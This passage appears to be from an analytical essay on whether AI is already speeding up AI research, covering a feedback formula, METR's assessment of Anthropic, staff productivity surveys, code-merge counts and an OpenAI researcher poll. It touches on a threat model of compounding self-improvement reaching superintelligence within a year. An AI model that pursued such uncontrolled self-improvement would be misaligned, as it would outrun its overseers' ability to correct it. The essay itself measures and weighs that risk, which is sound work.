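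Even a real doubling wouldn't show that the feedback sustains itself. By the formula 1/(1 − k), a k of 0.5 is enough to double the pace of progress, which then stops accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of 0.6 would imply about 2.4 times the pace, close to METR's result. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR staff researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounded. For that to happen, k would have to be above 1 already or rise past it soon. METR reported no sign of significant bottlenecks that would prevent this.

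The blogger Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that research must speed up by more than overall progress does, because AI helps with research but doesn't directly supply more chips. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms' efficiency used to triple each year, algorithms must improve about 3.4 times as fast to double the combined pace without faster compute growth.

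Staff using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure for an earlier model a few months before. If they are right, most of the gain in individual productivity hasn't reached the final result. But users can misjudge their own productivity, and these answers came from informal polls and interviews.

Counts of code are also inconclusive. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024. According to a separate note by METR (2026), coding may have become at least 23 times as fast while other work held the researchers back. It is also possible that coding sped up much less and the extra code was very valuable.

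In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who didn't work on METR's assessment, thinks it already has. In response to the assessment, Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say by how much. He promised the company's own analysis.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers measure the value of all the help the agents give, but the stopping rule depends on the value of the next improvement. An AI company also sells each improvement to all its customers, so, like the agent with a million goals, it can have good reason to keep improving its AI long after an agent with one errand would have stopped.
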